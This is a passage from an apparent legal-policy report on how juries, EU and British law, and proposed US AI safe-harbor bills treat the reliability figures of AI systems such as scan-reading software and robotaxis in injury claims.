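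The judges treated the two kinds of car differently even though they had also read that extensive research had found similar accident rates for both. They could reasonably have thought that a machine should cope with glare better than a person, but that would not explain the results of a second experiment. In it, another 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one, although the injuries were identical. The median was $100,000 for both, so the gap came largely from the highest awards.

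### Telling people that the car is safer

In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment with 6,200 participants in South Korea to test how jurors respond to comparisons between the safety of autonomous cars and human drivers. Some vignettes describe the car as better than human drivers at predicting and avoiding accidents, and others as equally good. The researchers also vary whether the car has the latest safety equipment, such as an infrared camera that might have prevented the nighttime crash. Participants divide the fault and set damages for pain and suffering.

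The two variations match the two sides of a legal dispute over whether to judge a car by its whole record or by whether a better design would have prevented the crash. If a better overall record reduces blame but evidence about the camera increases it, a maker could benefit from its car's average safety and still lose when an expert describes the missing improvement. The team finished collecting data in March 2026, but its public registration includes the study's design and not its results.

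Surveys suggest that a small advantage would not be enough. Marchant and Bazzi cite a survey in China in which people would tolerate automated vehicles four to five times safer than human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at about a hundred times safer. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are more than five times as safe as human drivers for injury crashes, just enough to be tolerated. However, the survey asked about risk in general, not about compensating an injured person.

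A claim of exceptional safety can also make a failure seem worse. Psychologists call this *betrayal aversion*. In one experiment, students awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. Marchant and Bazzi expect the same reaction to automated cars because safety is their main selling point. Telling the jury how much safer its cars are may persuade some jurors that a company was careful and make others feel that it broke a promise.

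### Punishing the company that did the calculation

In experiments from 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi tested how mock jurors react when a company has made the kind of comparison that Hand's formula calls for. According to Marchant and Bazzi, jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, if the manufacturer had done a cost-benefit analysis before deciding against a safety improvement. They also punished companies more when the analysis used a proper, higher value for a human life than when it used a lower figure based on compensatory damages. This may be because the higher figure gave jurors a larger number to start from.

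Real juries have reacted in a similar way. In 1999, a California jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors, nearly all of it in punitive damages, after people were severely burned when a drunk driver hit their GM car from behind. Jurors had seen a 1973 memo by a company engineer that weighed the cost of a safer fuel tank, about $8.59 per car, against the lives it would save. There was no evidence that General Motors ever used the memo to make a decision.

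A good safety analysis can hurt a company in front of a jury. Suppose the driverless shuttle company from the earlier example writes a memo saying that an $800,000 alert would prevent only $500,000 of injuries. The memo is a good defense to negligence under Hand's formula, but a jury may see it as proof that the company knew passengers would get hurt and put a dollar value on their injuries. A reliability figure carries some of the same risk, because a company that knows its system works 98 percent of the time also knows it fails 2 percent of the time.

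Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser also found that people often ignore how much activity produced a given number of accidents. Their participants judged a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips to be as reckless as one with two in 50,000, although the first had five times the accident rate. This judgment was partly defensible because there were so few accidents. If the two companies were equally safe and had four accidents between them, the one with fewer trips would have at least two of them about 13 percent of the time.

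Marchant and Bazzi think this *denominator blindness* could help makers of automated cars, because safer cars will have fewer accidents. But they will have fewer only while the fleet is small. If a fleet is five times safer per mile than human drivers but covers ten times the distance, it will have twice as many crashes. A jury that counts crashes and ignores miles would then judge the safer fleet more harshly.

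### The forecast and the first verdicts

Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that jurors would be particularly harsh in automated vehicle cases, awarding punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in earlier car cases. Besides betrayal aversion and the dislike of cost-benefit analysis, they pointed to people's fear of unfamiliar technology and to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an accident as more predictable once it has happened. They also listed things that could help a maker, such as a much better overall safety record and compliance with credible standards.

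The early verdicts partly support their warning that exaggerated safety claims and concealment lead to punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions both Tesla's overstatements and suggestions of deleted crash data in discussing the punitive award in *Benavides*. But juries had found for Tesla twice in 2023. The first of those trials concerned a Model S that swerved into a curb in Los Angeles. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that a distracted driver was to blame, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2023).

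In all three cases, a person was responsible for supervising the car, so the jury had someone else to blame. The forecast was mainly about cars that drive themselves, and robotaxi companies have so far settled their best-known injury suits.

### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in these experiments spend a few minutes on a short text, usually answer alone, and know that nobody will have to pay. A real jury discusses the case, which could make the effect of an error rate larger or smaller. In the brain bleed experiment, about 73 percent of participants sided with the patient when they weren't told the AI's false discovery rate, and about 49 percent did when they were. Suppose 12-person juries drawn from these groups always reached the verdict that most jurors favored at the start, and a tie favored the doctor. The patient would win about 92 percent of cases without the error rate and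 35 percent with it, widening the gap from 24 points to 57. Discussion could also shrink the gap if one juror pointed out that half of the AI's alarms were real.

Participants in the brain bleed experiment received the error rate as an established fact. At a trial, the patient's lawyer could question the defense expert about how the AI had been tested, and the patient's own expert could show the jury the bleed on the scan. If the bleed was obvious, the AI's error rate might hardly matter.

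A judge would also explain the law, but that might affect jurors' decisions less than one would hope. Marchant and Bazzi cite research in which hindsight bias persisted even after a judge warned jurors against it. Nguyen and colleagues taught participants some legal rules, including ones that award a victim nothing if their share of the fault passes a certain threshold, and showed them how each division of fault would affect the payout. Participants rarely moved their percentages across the threshold, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule.

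## European and British liability law

In almost all European injury claims, a judge rather than a jury decides what the evidence proves. In product cases, the European Union now requires the judge to presume certain facts when the claimant has too little information to prove them.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 directive behind the blood, pacemaker and hip cases. It covers only products that first reach the EU market or go into use after December 8, 2026. (The original text gave December 9, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Products sold earlier stay under the old law. Liability is still strict, so the patient whose brain bleed the scan reader missed would not have to prove that the maker was careless.

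### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, so Europe has settled a question that OpenAI is still contesting in American courts. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble adds that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. A university laboratory that posts a scan reader online for free would not be liable, but a company that sold a product containing the same code would be.

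The patient can claim even though the hospital bought the software. If the maker is in California, she can sue the company that imported the software into the EU. The maker can't limit its liability to her by contract, so a clause in which the hospital accepts a 2 percent error rate would not affect her claim. The maker also can't reduce her compensation because the hospital was careless, though national law may let the maker recover part of it from the hospital.

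Frequent updates make the starting date harder to apply. If a hospital bought the software in 2025 and the maker heavily retrained it in 2027, a court might treat the retrained version as a new product covered by the directive. The court could reason from the directive's ten-year limit on claims, which restarts when a substantially modified product goes on the market. A routine bug fix probably would not count as a substantial modification.

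### The safety a person may expect

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The judge must consider all the circumstances, and several that the article lists affect how much weight a reliability figure deserves.

One factor is how the maker presents the product, including its label and instructions. A maker that advertises 98 percent accuracy leads people to expect it. If the instructions also warn that the software misses one small bleed in ten, the maker can argue that nobody was entitled to expect better on small bleeds. Another factor is foreseeable use. If the maker knew that hospitals let the software clear scans overnight, a figure from a trial in which radiologists checked every result would be a poor defense. The judge must also consider how the software might interact with other equipment,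 such as a new scanner, and what happens if the software keeps learning after sale.

The item least favorable to makers covers products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as smoke alarms. The judge must take into account any failure to fulfill that purpose. The patient could argue that software for flagging brain bleeds is also such a product. If the court agreed, the missed bleed would itself be evidence of a defect, whatever the software's average record. But it would be one circumstance among several, and the maker could reply that no diagnostic test catches every case. A sensible judge would ask which bleeds the public may expect such software to catch, much as the Court of Appeal did with the misread smears.

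The directive also changes the date a judge uses to assess what people could expect of a product. Under the old law it was the date of supply, so the court in the Pinnacle hip case asked what people could expect in 2002. Under the directive, if the maker keeps control of a product after selling it, the judge uses the date that control ends. A maker that can still send updates has control. The scan reader's maker would therefore have to meet the expectations of the day the software read the patient's scan, which could be years after the sale.

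A claimant can't prove a defect merely by showing that a better version came out later. But a maker can't escape liability by arguing that the software was safe when sold if the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The preamble also incorporates the pacemaker ruling. For products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find one item defective because another in the same production series has proved defective. All copies of a software version are identical, so a version fits the idea of a production series better than a batch of pacemakers does. It remains unsettled whether scan-reading software counts as a product with especially high safety expectations.

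### Getting the test data

A patient who knows only the advertised 98 percent can't tell whether the system does much worse on scans like hers. Under Article 9, once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The stored scan and a radiologist's opinion that the bleed was visible should be enough. Katelyn Dickson had no such help in her American suit over the Dexcom glucose monitor.

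The patient's lawyers would want every trial the maker ran, the results by size of bleed and type of scanner, and complaints from other hospitals. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that they may have to compile and organize evidence so that a court can understand it. It also notes that in many member states internal legal advice from a company's own lawyers isn't privileged, so a legal department's memo about a disappointing trial could be shown to the judge.

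Suppose the data show that the software missed 11 of 100 small bleeds. The 95 percent confidence interval for that miss rate runs from about 6 to 19 percent, so even the lower end is about three times the 2 percent error rate the maker advertised. The patient could argue that the software was defective for small bleeds, and the maker would have to explain why its advertising didn't mention them.

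A maker that never tested its software on small bleeds has no such data to disclose, and a court probably could not order it to run a new trial. Other laws reduce the advantage of not testing. Makers of medical software have to evaluate it clinically before selling it in the EU. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect for AI in medical devices, those systems will also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions will have to include it.

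### Presumptions, and how a maker rebuts them

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the patient, but it lists situations in which the judge must presume a defect, causation or both unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

| What the patient shows | What the judge presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
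| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causation is likely | Defect, causation or both |

A reliability figure could help the maker argue that there was no obvious malfunction. Software that everybody expects to miss a few bleeds hasn't obviously malfunctioned when it misses a faint one. The argument is much weaker if the bleed was large and plain. It would be weaker still for a robotaxi that ran a red light, no matter how many junctions it had crossed safely.

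The 98 percent figure would hardly help a maker that had withheld its test data. The judge would presume a defect because the patient couldn't check the data behind the figure, and citing the figure alone would not solve that problem.

The last presumption matters most in countries with a demanding standard of proof. Suppose an update made the software miss 2.5 times as many bleeds, without preventing any misses. By the relative risk formula, the update caused 60 percent of the misses. An Irish judge, who decides on the balance of probabilities, might accept that as proof that the update caused the patient's injury. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, and 60 percent is far below that. Under the new rule, if proof is excessively difficult, the German judge would have to presume causation once the patient showed that it was likely. The directive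 sets no numerical threshold for "likely", and courts may interpret it differently. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make "excessive difficulties" easier to prove, and it's unclear whether the directive allows such wording.

The overall accuracy of the new version would not rebut the presumption. If the old version missed 1 percent of bleeds, the new one misses 2.5 percent, and one patient in 100 has a bleed, overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.015 percentage points. The maker could truthfully call both versions 98 percent accurate. It would have a better rebuttal if it ran the patient's scan through the old version and that version also missed the bleed, because the update would then have made no difference to her. Software makers can often run this kind of test, which is not possible with a broken hip implant or a used bag of blood.

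The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be. German law generally requires a party facing a legal presumption to prove the opposite, a much heavier burden than in American federal courts, which usually require the party only to produce some contrary evidence.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 keeps the development risks defense, and the maker still has to prove it. The EU's Court of Justice explained the old version of this defense in 1997, in a case the Commission brought against Britain. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not the industry's usual practice. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably have been expected to know of the work.

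Under the new directive, the relevant period includes the whole time the maker controls the product. Suppose researchers publish a paper in March showing that the software fails on images from a new scanner. The maker might still have the defense against a claim by a patient injured in February, but probably not against a claim by one injured in September, even if the hospital bought the software years earlier.

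The 98 percent figure doesn't establish the defense, because a defect that affects one scan in fifty, or even far fewer, is easy to find. If the software fails on 1 percent of images from a particular scanner, a test on 300 such images has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. A fault that appears once in a million scans would take about 3 million scans to find with the same confidence, so the maker can plausibly say that no trial would have caught it. But a thousand hospitals using the software on ten scans a day each would reach 3 million scans in 300 days. After that, the defense may depend on whether anyone could have checked those scans against the patients' later diagnoses.

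Member states can opt out of the defense in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether and Hungary will limit it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany will keep it, except for products of genetic engineering.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Many member states will miss the December 9 deadline for writing the directive into their own law. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Another 12 had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

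Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it will apply from December 9 and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Sweden will probably miss the December 9 deadline by about three weeks, because the committee responsible for the bill supported a start date of January 1, 2027, according to a notice from the Swedish parliament, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but the government had still not put a bill before parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

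A patient in a country that has not adopted the directive into national law on time can't rely on it directly against a private company. The court has to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but may not be able to stretch an old statute to cover standalone software. The patient might then have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The AI Liability Directive

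The product directive would not help the patient against the hospital, which neither made nor imported the scan reader. She would need to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier, on the same day as the new product directive.

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the judge would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The judge would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did, if the claimant could show three things:

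- The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage (or the judge had presumed a breach).
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output.
- The output had caused the damage.

A breach by the maker of a high-risk system had to concern specific duties under the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. The hospital's breach could be a failure to follow the instructions for use.

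The defendant could have rebutted the presumption, and comparing error rates might have been the best way to do it. Suppose the maker carelessly left small bleeds out of the training data, and the software missed 11 in 100 of them. The maker adds the data, retrains the software and finds that it still misses 10 in 100. If retraining removes misses without adding any, the carelessness caused about one in 11 of the original misses, so it probably didn't cause the software to miss the patient's bleed. If the retrained software misses only 3 in 100, the carelessness caused 8 of the 11, and the presumption stands. The software's overall accuracy wouldn't matter in either case.

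In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work program because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Technology companies had argued that the proposal duplicated the product directive and the AI Act. Axel Voss, the German politician steering it through the European Parliament, objected that companies and victims would face a patchwork of national rules without it.

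The case for reviving the AI Liability Directive rests on gaps in the Product Liability Directive, which mainly covers death, injury, property damage and loss of private data. A job applicant wrongly screened out by a faulty AI system has suffered none of these. The Product Liability Directive also doesn't cover a hospital that misuses sound software.

But the withdrawn text would have helped claimants only modestly, because they would usually still have had to prove fault before the judge presumed causation. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor who studied the question for the European Parliament in 2025, thought the fault-based approach inadequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. Under strict liability, an operator could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen a very reliable system, although reliability would still affect how often it had to pay. The main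 objection is that strict liability might discourage a hospital from using software that misses fewer bleeds than its doctors.

### A fatality target for automated vehicles

Before a company can sell a fully automated vehicle in the EU, a national authority has to approve the type. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical rules for that approval and gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A manufacturer can use another measure if it shows that its system carries no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

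By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the target. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to log them. A maker therefore can't prove compliance by road testing before sale and has to rely largely on simulations, test tracks and an audit of its safety management.

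Counting hours instead of miles also makes the target stricter per mile for faster vehicles. A shuttle that averages 10 mph covers 100 million miles in 10 million hours, so it could have one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2013. A car that averages 60 mph could have only one per 600 million miles.

Meeting an optional target for average deaths would not defeat an injury claim. The EU Product Liability Directive treats safety requirements as one circumstance in deciding whether a product is defective. It exempts a maker if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but that covers a maker whom the law forced to build an unsafe vehicle. An optional target doesn't require a car to run a red light, so the exemption would not apply if one did.

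Breaking the regulation could matter more. The regulation requires automated vehicles to obey local traffic rules, so a pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light could ask the judge to presume a defect. But one death would not show that a fleet had missed the 10⁻⁷ target, just as one bad reading would not show that a glucose monitor had broken the American accuracy rule.

### Vehicle keepers in Germany

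An injured pedestrian in Germany would usually not need to prove a defect. Under the Road Traffic Act, the *keeper* of a motor vehicle, normally the person or company that runs it at its own expense, is strictly liable for injuries its operation causes, so neither careful driving nor a fleet's safety record is a defense. The keeper escapes liability to a pedestrian only in cases of force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. Insurance is compulsory, and the pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer.

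The Act limits compensation for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function was in use. Someone who can prove fault can recover more. When two vehicles collide, the judge divides the loss mainly according to how much each contributed to the crash. A keeper can avoid paying the other if even an ideal driver, a standard well above the average driver's, could not have prevented it. The judge applies this test to the individual crash rather than to the fleet.

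In July 2026 Germany's Bundestag scheduled a vote on a bill that would make e-scooter keepers liable in a similar way (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*).

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorize a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. The government must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

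The first aim is stricter than matching the average. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 10 percent of miles but cause half of injuries. The other drivers then have an injury rate 44 percent below average, so a fleet with a rate 30 percent below average would still fall short. British criminal law already uses a similar standard: a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below that of a competent and careful driver.

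The Act leaves the method of measuring safety to the principles. An official could compare injury rates over millions of miles, or ask whether a careful driver would have made each maneuver. A vehicle might pass the first test but fail the second at one kind of junction. The government began asking for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

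Authorization is not a defense to an injury claim. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or careless driving. If the owner is a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, the owner pays instead.

Suppose a robotaxi from a fleet five times safer than human drivers hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car. In an ordinary negligence claim, the child would lose if a careful driver could not have stopped in time. Under the 2018 Act, the question is whether the vehicle at least partly caused the accident. The Act doesn't define causation closely, so the insurer could still argue that only the child caused it. The insurer could also seek to reduce the damages because the child was careless, though judges expect less care from young children. The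 fleet's average safety record would not help the insurer with either argument.

The AI system's safety record becomes relevant after the insurer has paid, because the insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else responsible for the accident. If the insurer sues the manufacturer, it normally has to prove negligence or a defect, and the manufacturer can offer its safety figures in reply. The insurer will often have its own claims data, and both companies can afford experts. A good record should also lower the premium, since the insurer expects to pay fewer claims.

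### Software under the 1987 Act

A patient injured by an AI scan reader in England has no insurer with a similar duty to pay. Her product claim would come under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. In 1996 a Court of Appeal judge commented that a computer program is not itself goods, although the disk that carries it is. Software built into a scanner is therefore covered as part of the scanner, but software that a hospital downloads may not be. If it isn't, she would have to prove negligence.

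The new EU directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement it by the same December deadline as the member states. Patients injured by the same program could then use the new disclosure rules and presumptions in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Copying the EU directive would give manufacturers one set of rules for Britain and the EU. If the present burden of proof stayed, an English patient would still have to prove a defect without the help of presumptions, as the claimants in the Pinnacle hip case had to.

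## American laws and bills that would make a safety standard a defense

American courts, like European ones, usually treat compliance with a safety standard as one piece of evidence, so a company can meet every applicable standard and still lose an injury case. A few legislatures have changed this for products in general, and since 2025 lawmakers in Congress, California, Illinois and Florida have proposed new protections for AI companies.

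### When a whole industry lags

The ordinary rule owes much to Learned Hand's 1932 judgment in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although hardly any tug companies supplied receivers at the time, Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

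Makers of scan-reading software could lag in the same way. Suppose they all report overall accuracy above 97 percent and none tests on small bleeds. A jury could still find them careless if such a test would have cost $50,000 and revealed a fault that disabled several patients.

A government safety standard carries more weight than industry practice when a product violates it, but not when a product complies. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement on product liability, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance proves less because regulations often set only minimums and may be years old. The Restatement's commentary allows a court to treat compliance as decisive if the regulation is recent, addresses the exact issue in the case and came out of a thorough, expert process. The accuracy limits for glucose monitors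 might qualify, but a general duty to test software would not.

### The Texas presumption

Texas gives manufacturers more protection. If a product complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question, the court presumes the maker is not liable for the product's design. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented information the government needed. Several other states, including Colorado and Tennessee, also have presumptions for products that meet government standards.

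A manufacturer can lose the defense if the standard does not govern the risk at issue. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), a driver died in a frontal crash when her airbag did not open, and her family blamed a faulty wiring connector. Kia had passed the federal crash tests, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the presumption did not apply because the federal standard did not address the risk of a bad connector.

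The presumption would probably not help the maker of the hospital's scan reader, because the FDA's rule for such software sets no limit on missed bleeds. If the FDA required, for instance, the lower confidence bound for sensitivity to be at least 95 percent, a patient in Texas would have to show that this threshold was too low or that the maker had hidden its results on small bleeds. She could support the first claim with evidence that rival programs found 99 percent of bleeds at a similar price.

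### Why vehicle makers rarely get preemption

Makers of medical devices can sometimes get injury claims dismissed on the ground that federal law displaces those claims, but this is harder for carmakers. The Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 forbids states to set their own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But it also contains a *saving clause*, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

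The Supreme Court nevertheless found preemption in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing a seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that this made the design defective. Federal rules at the time required only some of each maker's new cars to have automatic restraints, which could be airbags or other devices. The Court ruled five to four that the regulator had wanted makers to introduce a mix of devices gradually. A jury verdict that every car needed an airbag would have frustrated that plan, so the claim failed despite the saving clause.

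*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited that reasoning. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while sitting in a minivan's rear aisle seat, which had only a lap belt. The federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, and Mazda argued that a lawsuit could not take away that choice. The Court unanimously let the family sue, because the regulator had allowed lap belts mainly to save money and had no particular interest in keeping both kinds in use.

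No federal standard covers driving software, so a robotaxi company has nothing to base a *Geier* argument on. Suppose the regulator required automated fleets to have at most half the human injury rate, the kind of threshold Geistfeld proposes. The saving clause would still allow ordinary claims against a fleet that met this threshold. Suppose the regulator also let makers choose between cameras and laser sensors because it wanted both technologies to develop. A suit claiming that every car needs lasers might conflict with that decision, but a suit over a car that ran a red light would not.

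Congress has considered automated driving bills that would require makers to document safety rather than meet a set crash rate. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required makers to certify how they were addressing safety, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2026 House bill of the same name would require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The maker could include a target for crashes or deaths, but would choose that target itself. If Congress leaves the saving clause alone, a good safety case would help the maker persuade a jury but would not block the suit.

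### What the AI bills ask companies to show

The proposed safe harbors (rules that limit or remove liability for those who meet a stated condition) differ greatly in how much protection they offer. This table compares them with the Texas rule.

| Law or bill | What the company must show | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Texas presumption, in force | To the court: compliance with a federal standard that governs the risk | Presumption against liability for the design |
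| RISE Act, federal bill | To the public and professional users: technical documents about the AI | Developer's immunity when a licensed professional uses the AI |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | To a state-designated private body: good safety practices | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, May 2025 version | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took care |
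| California SB 813, as enacted | To an auditor: whatever the audit standard requires | None; the audit is evidence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | To the public: a safety protocol and a transparency report | Immunity for catastrophic harm, unless the developer was reckless or intended it |

None of the AI bills in the table sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure rate. A company would earn protection by publishing documents or satisfying an assessor. The early versions of SB 813 would have let a private assessor, rather than the legislature, choose the threshold.

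### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would require a developer to publish two documents before releasing its AI. The first is a *model card*, which describes the training data, test methods, performance metrics and known limitations. The second is a *model specification*, which contains the instructions that shape how the AI behaves. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to tell professional users how the AI is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

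In return, the developer would be immune when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the AI for a client and the AI made an error. The immunity would override state injury law. It would not cover recklessness, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The maker of the scan reader could publish a card stating that its software misses 2 percent of all bleeds and 11 percent of small ones. A competitor that disclosed on its card that its software misses 40 percent of bleeds would get the same immunity. The bill relies on doctors to read the cards and avoid the worse product, or at least check its results.

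In the hypothetical case, however, no radiologist looked at the patient's scan until morning. The bill defines a learned professional as a licensed individual who exercises independent judgment when using such tools. The patient could argue that nobody exercised judgment about her scan, so the immunity would not apply. The maker would have a stronger claim to immunity if a radiologist had looked at the scan and agreed with the software. The bill therefore gives makers a reason to insist on human review, although the reviewer would then carry more of the legal risk.

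A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the AI to fail. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its software does badly on images from a new scanner, but doesn't update its documents. If the software misses a patient's bleed on March 15, she would have no claim against the developer unless she could show recklessness. A patient injured on April 15 could sue, but only if the missing update caused her injury, perhaps because the hospital would have stopped using the software on that scanner had it been warned.

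A developer might also keep its immunity after publishing an inflated accuracy figure. The exception covers *knowing* misrepresentation, so a developer that carelessly published 98 percent when the true figure was 93 could claim an honest mistake. The patient would answer that the card did not meet the bill's standard, which requires a developer to describe its product at least as rigorously as others in the industry do.

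The bill has not moved. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*, a legislative tracker, still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

### The AI LEAD Act

A rival bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make AI companies easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced it in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim and classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question OpenAI is contesting in court. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could all sue, even over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

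Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, according to PolicyRisk's summary (*AI LEAD Act*). These standards are familiar from state law, and none includes a reliability figure. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In late August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced.

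### How California's safe harbor became a rule of evidence

California's SB 813 began as the most generous of these proposals to defendants. The March 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. If a system was certified when it caused harm, everyone responsible for it would have had a complete defense to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

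The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that the bill came close to granting total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

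The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. An injured person already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have changed little. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

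By the summer of 2026, California's SB 813 no longer included the liability protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would have written two sets of voluntary standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for best practice. Lawmakers removed the commission and its standards on August 24, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change.

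Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, together with a law creating a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). A state agency has until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which companies are not required to hire. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

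After a year and a half of negotiation, California had therefore adopted roughly the rule that courts already apply to safety standards. The wording could still help a defendant who wants the jury to hear about an audit, because a judge could hardly exclude the audit as irrelevant. But the wording applies to any such audit, whatever the result. If the scan reader's auditor had warned about small bleeds and the maker had done nothing, the patient's lawyers would introduce the audit as evidence.

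The audits may not measure reliability, because the law defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find that the maker records every complaint and reviews every update, yet never calculate how many bleeds the software misses.

### Illinois and Florida

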